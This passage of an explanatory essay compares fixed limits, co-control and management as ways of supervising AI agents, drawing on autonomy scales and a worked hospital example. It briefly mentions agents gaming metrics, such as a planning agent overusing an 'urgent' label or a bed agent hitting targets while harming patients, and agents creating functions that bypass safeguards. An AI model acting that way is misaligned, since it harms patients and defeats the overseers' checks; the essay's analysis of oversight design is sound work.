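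Overseers also have to detect a problem early enough to remedy it. Banks can often reverse a fraudulent payment that they discover later, so they don't have to stop every one as it happens. A hospital can't reverse a fatal dose, so it has to catch the error before giving the drug.

Manheim and Homewood use a factory example to show that control and oversight are hard to separate. Machines make a product, and an inspector rejects faulty items. If the system is the production line alone, the inspector is outside it and corrects its failures, which is oversight. If the system also includes the inspector, the inspector is a human in the loop and the same inspection is control. Manheim and Homewood let managers define the system either way, as long as the managers state what the inspection is for and how it works.

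Suppose the line makes 1,000 toasters a day, 20 of them faulty, and the inspector rejects 15 of those. Five faulty toasters reach customers whichever label the company uses, but the company could report more controls by redrawing the boundary.

Naming a specific harm removes most of the ambiguity about whether a method counts as control. An inspection before sale can prevent a customer from getting an electric shock, so it is control with respect to that harm, but it comes too late to prevent wasted materials or an injury to a worker on the line. Manheim and Homewood ask developers to document the risks each method addresses, the conditions it needs and the ways it can fail. This record would make it harder to present the inspector as protection against every risk in the factory.

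They also rate supervision on a five-level "maturity model", adapted from one by Microsoft:

1. The team has not defined the risks, and any safeguards give false assurance.
2. The team has a patchy view of the risks and often claims to have addressed ones it hasn't.
3. The team publicly and correctly matches risks to methods, but does not cover every important risk.
4. The team matches risks to suitable safeguards, but only at some stages of development or without continuous monitoring.
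5. The team covers all appropriate risks, including those disclosed for similar systems. It publishes its safeguards before even internal use and watches for new risks.

These levels depend more on a team's process than on its results. A hospital that tested its safeguards thoroughly but published nothing could not reach level 3, and level 5 does not explicitly require a team to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

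Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring results by multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose reviewers see half of an agent's bad decisions (coverage), recognise 80% of those (detection) and correct 75% of the ones they recognise (remediation). They then correct 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 30% of the bad decisions.

For some systems, no existing method is enough. If a system can do harm faster than people can react, and nobody can define its limits in advance, neither a human supervisor nor fixed limits will reliably prevent the harm. The most advanced AI may also pose risks that nobody has thought of. Liability and incident reports may help prevent a disaster from happening again, but they can't stop it from happening the first time. Manheim and Homewood therefore advise against treating control or oversight as sufficient to make such systems safe.

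They also argue that nobody can usefully oversee a language model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often don't understand the effects. This claim seems too strong for small changes, which programmers review every day. By contrast, they accept that a text adventure game may need neither control nor oversight.

### What levels of autonomy hide

A common shortcut is to grade a system by how much it does alone and to add safeguards as the grade rises. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten such levels for remotely controlled underwater vehicles, but they became a model for many later scales.

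In the most often quoted version of the scale, the computer at levels 2 to 4 offers options, narrows them down or recommends one, and the person always decides, which is a mild form of co-control. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 on, it acts first. It always reports to the person afterward at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when it judges a report necessary at level 9. A person can use the reports to manage a level 7 system, but at level 9 may never learn what needs correcting. Level 10, where the computer ignores the person, seems to allow none of the three arrangements.

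The scale does not account for full control through fixed limits. A thermostat switches the boiler on and off without anyone's approval or any notification, which would put it near level 10, but the householder has full control of the temperature.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role. They imagine asking the same agent at each level to research the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

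| User's role | What happens in the example | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Close to full control of the agent's actions, but not of its accuracy |
| 2. Collaborator | Both work on the plan and divide the tasks; the user can take over the agent's work | Co-control of the plan, management of delegated tasks and traded control after a takeover |
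| 3. Consultant | The agent leads; the user gives advice and can pause it, but can't take over | Management with frequent correction |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action | Management by exception, with a human veto on some actions |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the report alone; the user can read its log or switch it off | Management only from one task to the next |

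The names of the levels can mislead because different scales use the same name for different roles. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the "consultant" is the user, and the agent leads. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another scale, by Morris and colleagues, in which the "consultant" is an AI that works only when a person calls on it. A hospital that ordered a "consultant-level" agent could therefore get one that leads the work or one that works only when called on.

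An agent's autonomy level is also a poor guide to its risk. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from an agent's capabilities and tools. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many powerful tools may keep asking its user for advice. The calculator agent has more autonomy but can do much less harm. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous governance at higher ones. If applied alone, that rule would place the strictest governance on the calculator agent.

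The same framework describes the observer as only able to monitor, whereas Feng and colleagues also give the observer an emergency off-switch. That switch is the observer's only authority while the agent runs, so leaving it out changes the arrangement considerably.

A lower level of autonomy may also add little protection. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a user's simple approval first, and conclude that the risks are similar. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automated workplaces that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Approvers and observers of AI agents can easily end up in the same position.

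Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then add user involvement until the agent succeeded often enough. But this test mixes autonomy with capability, which they want to keep separate, because an agent that stops to wait for approval would fail the first round just as an agent that can't do the task would.

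Manheim and Homewood add that these scales mainly describe who decides and acts, while many failures begin when someone misunderstands the situation. After the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the pilots had nearly the highest level of human authority on such a scale, but they did not recognise the stall.

### Five questions about each decision

It makes more sense to choose an arrangement for each kind of decision than for a whole system. Five questions narrow the choice:

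1. **Can people write the limits down?** If they can state what the system must never do in terms a machine can check, they should fix those limits in advance, whatever the other answers are.
2. **Can people undo the harm?** If they can undo it before it matters, they can let the system act and correct the results. If they can't, something has to prevent the harm.
3. **How fast does the system act?** People can share or approve a decision only if they can step in before the harm is permanent. Otherwise designers have to slow the system down or rely on fixed limits.
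4. **Can a person judge the output?** Approval means little if the person can't tell a good proposal from a bad one. Management can still work if they can judge the results.
5. **How many decisions are there?** A doctor can discuss ten decisions a day with an agent, but not 10,000. Fan-out and the arithmetic of spot checks show roughly how much one person can cover.

Designers should start with fixed limits. For the decisions that remain, management is suitable if people can measure the results and repair mistakes. Co-control is suitable if mistakes may be permanent but the decisions are slow, few and within a person's ability to judge. If mistakes may be permanent and people can't judge the decisions or keep up with them, none of the three is adequate, and the designers have to change the task or not automate it.

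They also need to know whether the system can safely stop. The University of York distinguishes systems that people can turn off without undesirable consequences from those that have to keep operating to remain safe.

These questions are rules of thumb, and nobody has tested whether designers who use them make better choices.

### A hospital that uses all three

Suppose a hospital wants AI agents to adjust infusion pumps, allocate beds and help doctors draft treatment plans.

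| Question | Pump doses | Bed allocation | Treatment plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people write the limits down? | Yes, as a maximum rate for each drug | Only a few, such as isolating infectious patients | Only in part |
| Can people undo the harm? | Often not | Usually, by moving the patient | Often not |
| How fast does the system act? | In seconds | In minutes | In hours, with time for discussion |
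| Can a person judge the output? | Yes, but not continuously | Yes, mainly from the results | A doctor usually can |
| How many decisions are there? | Thousands a day | Hundreds a day | A few a day for each doctor |
| Suitable arrangement | Full control of the maximum dose | Management | Co-control |

#### Dose limits

The pharmacists set a maximum rate for each drug, and the pump enforces it whatever the agent requests. Suppose the limit for one drug is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per hour. For a 70-kilogram patient, the pump allows up to 7 milligrams an hour, so it rejects a request for 70 milligrams an hour caused by a misplaced decimal point.

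The pump would still accept a request for 6 milligrams for a patient who needs 2. If someone had entered the patient's weight in pounds, as 154, it would allow 15.4 milligrams. The hospital therefore fully controls the maximum dose only if the recorded weight is right, and a doctor still has to prescribe a narrower range for each patient. Manheim and Homewood note that even pumps with fixed dose ranges and continuous human monitoring can fail through miscommunication or alert fatigue.

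Testers can check the limits by requesting rates just below, at and above the maximum for every drug and confirming that the pump rejects all those above it. They should repeat the test after every software update. If the pump delivers even one dose above the limit, the control has failed. Frequent bypasses by staff are an earlier warning, because they suggest that the limit is wrong for some patients.

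Staff may need to exceed a limit in an emergency. Shneiderman gives the example of firefighters, who can temporarily take control of elevators. The hospital could give doctors a similar override that the agent can't use. The hospital also needs a fallback in case the agent fails, since a pump that supports a patient's blood pressure can't simply stop. The pump could continue at the last rate a doctor approved and alert a nurse.

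#### Bed allocation

The hospital tells the bed agent to shorten waits in the emergency department without moving patients unnecessarily. The agent chooses the beds, and a bed manager corrects bad placements and adjusts the goals. The agent can't break the fixed rule that infectious patients must be isolated, because moving one out of a shared room later wouldn't undo any infections that had already occurred.

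Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. Here the hospital gives up control of who gets which bed but keeps control of whether infectious patients share a room.

To test whether management works, the hospital could choose at random which weeks to use the agent and which to use its old method, so that a quiet month is less likely to make the agent look good. The hospital should compare waiting times, the number of patients moved at night, and the number who end up on the wrong ward. If the average wait falls from five hours to four while night moves double, the agent is meeting its target in a way that harms patients.

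The bed manager's corrections need checking too. If the agent makes 20 bad placements a week and the manager corrects 30% of them, as in the calculation above, 14 remain. That may be acceptable if visitors only have to walk further, but not if patients miss treatment.

#### Treatment plans

The doctor writes a provisional plan before reading the agent's draft, and the two then work out a final version. The agent can hold a prescription that conflicts with the patient's other drugs until the doctor has answered its objection. The doctor can reject anything the agent proposes, and makes the final decision if they still disagree.

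The hospital should ask specialists to compare plans made by doctors alone, by the agent alone, and by both together, without telling them who made each plan. If the joint plans are worse than the agent's own, the arrangement is not improving decisions, though it may still be useful for accountability.

The hospital can also plant errors in drafts for simulated patients. If doctors catch 34 of 40, their detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 93%. A falling detection rate and faster approvals together would be a clear sign of failure. Fewer changes by doctors would not be enough to show failure, because the drafts may have improved.

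#### Problems between the parts

Each arrangement may work well on its own and still cause problems for the others. If the planning agent learns that patients it labels urgent get beds sooner, it may apply the label too freely, and the bed agent will then give beds to the wrong patients. A doctor who receives alerts about pumps, beds and plans may start to dismiss all of them. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the whole design, including the total number of alerts each person receives.

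A change of use can also undermine a good design. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose oversight assumes that a passenger could take over. The assumption fails if someone uses the car to transport children. In the hospital, dose limits set for adults could be dangerously high on a children's ward.

### Systems that fit none of the three

An agent could fail all five questions if it has access to a company's whole computer system and works at machine speed on tasks that nobody can fully specify. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should build such an agent.

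Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, oppose systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They describe five levels of agent. At the fourth, people determine which functions exist, and the system chooses which to use and when. At the fifth, the system can create new functions, including some that might bypass a safeguard. They find that risks to safety, privacy and security grow with autonomy, and see no clear benefit in moving to the fifth level. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

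As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a strong argument for keeping people in decisions about nuclear war, but it is less relevant to an agent that edits spreadsheets.

An agent's level depends heavily on how one interprets "beyond predefined constraints". A programming agent writes and runs new code, which would place it at the fifth level. But if file permissions reliably keep it out of the payments folder, it is still working within constraints. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but whether that is true depends on the definition used.

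Feng and colleagues see two possible uses for agents that work without user involvement. Such agents could run in a closed simulation, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, or work on problems so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse. Neither use justifies removing limits. The simulation is itself a limit, and on complex problems, fixed permissions can restrict what an agent may do even when it works without a user's advice.

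Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, is more confident about keeping control. Bryson (2026) makes the case to NATO members and partners in *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary*. In an earlier chapter, Bryson and Theodorou argued that the legal and technical problems of maintaining control are fairly well understood. They thought it was harder to find the social and political will to hold people accountable for what they build and use.

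Bryson (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, describes an AI companion as a company's product, made of a trained model, guardrails and stored information about each user. She calls it "by no means autonomous", though it may seem like an independent friend. This correction is useful because calling a machine autonomous can distract people from the company that could change it.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that simply placing a person in front of a military AI system doesn't reduce its risks. This is only a minor problem for Bryson's view, because she relies more on sound engineering and accountability than on a lone operator. Manheim and Homewood's doubts about advanced AI are a bigger problem for it. A company can own a system and be fully accountable for it without knowing how to prevent it from doing harm.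 Accountability gives the company a strong reason to look for a method, but one may not exist.

In *Out of Control*, Kelly accepts some loss of control in exchange for adaptability. He contrasts "clockware", which works through a fixed sequence of steps, with "swarmware", in which many parts act at once and influence one another. He recommends clockware for jobs where control matters most and swarmware for those where adaptability matters most. Swarmware can keep working when parts of it fail and can respond to situations its makers didn't foresee, but it is wasteful and slow to start. The Internet, his example, is very hard to bring down as a whole but can spread harmful programs.

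Kelly expected most jobs to need a mixture of swarmware and tighter control. He says unplanned novelty is fun in a video game but would be an emergency in air traffic control. He also bet that people would give up some of the adaptability of autonomous robots to stop them from going off on their own. The hospital follows his advice by setting fixed dose limits for an adaptable agent.

But his trade-off leaves out who bears the risk. Internet users get both the resilience and the harmful programs. A hospital that loosened its dose limits might save staff time, while its patients bore the risk.

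There is a strong case for not building or running an agent that could do permanent harm when no method of supervision is adequate. This case doesn't depend on Mitchell and colleagues' broader claim that risk always grows with autonomy. It is compatible with Bryson's view, since people keep control by refusing to deploy the system. But if they do deploy it, they may not be able to reverse that decision. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can run it and remove its safeguards.
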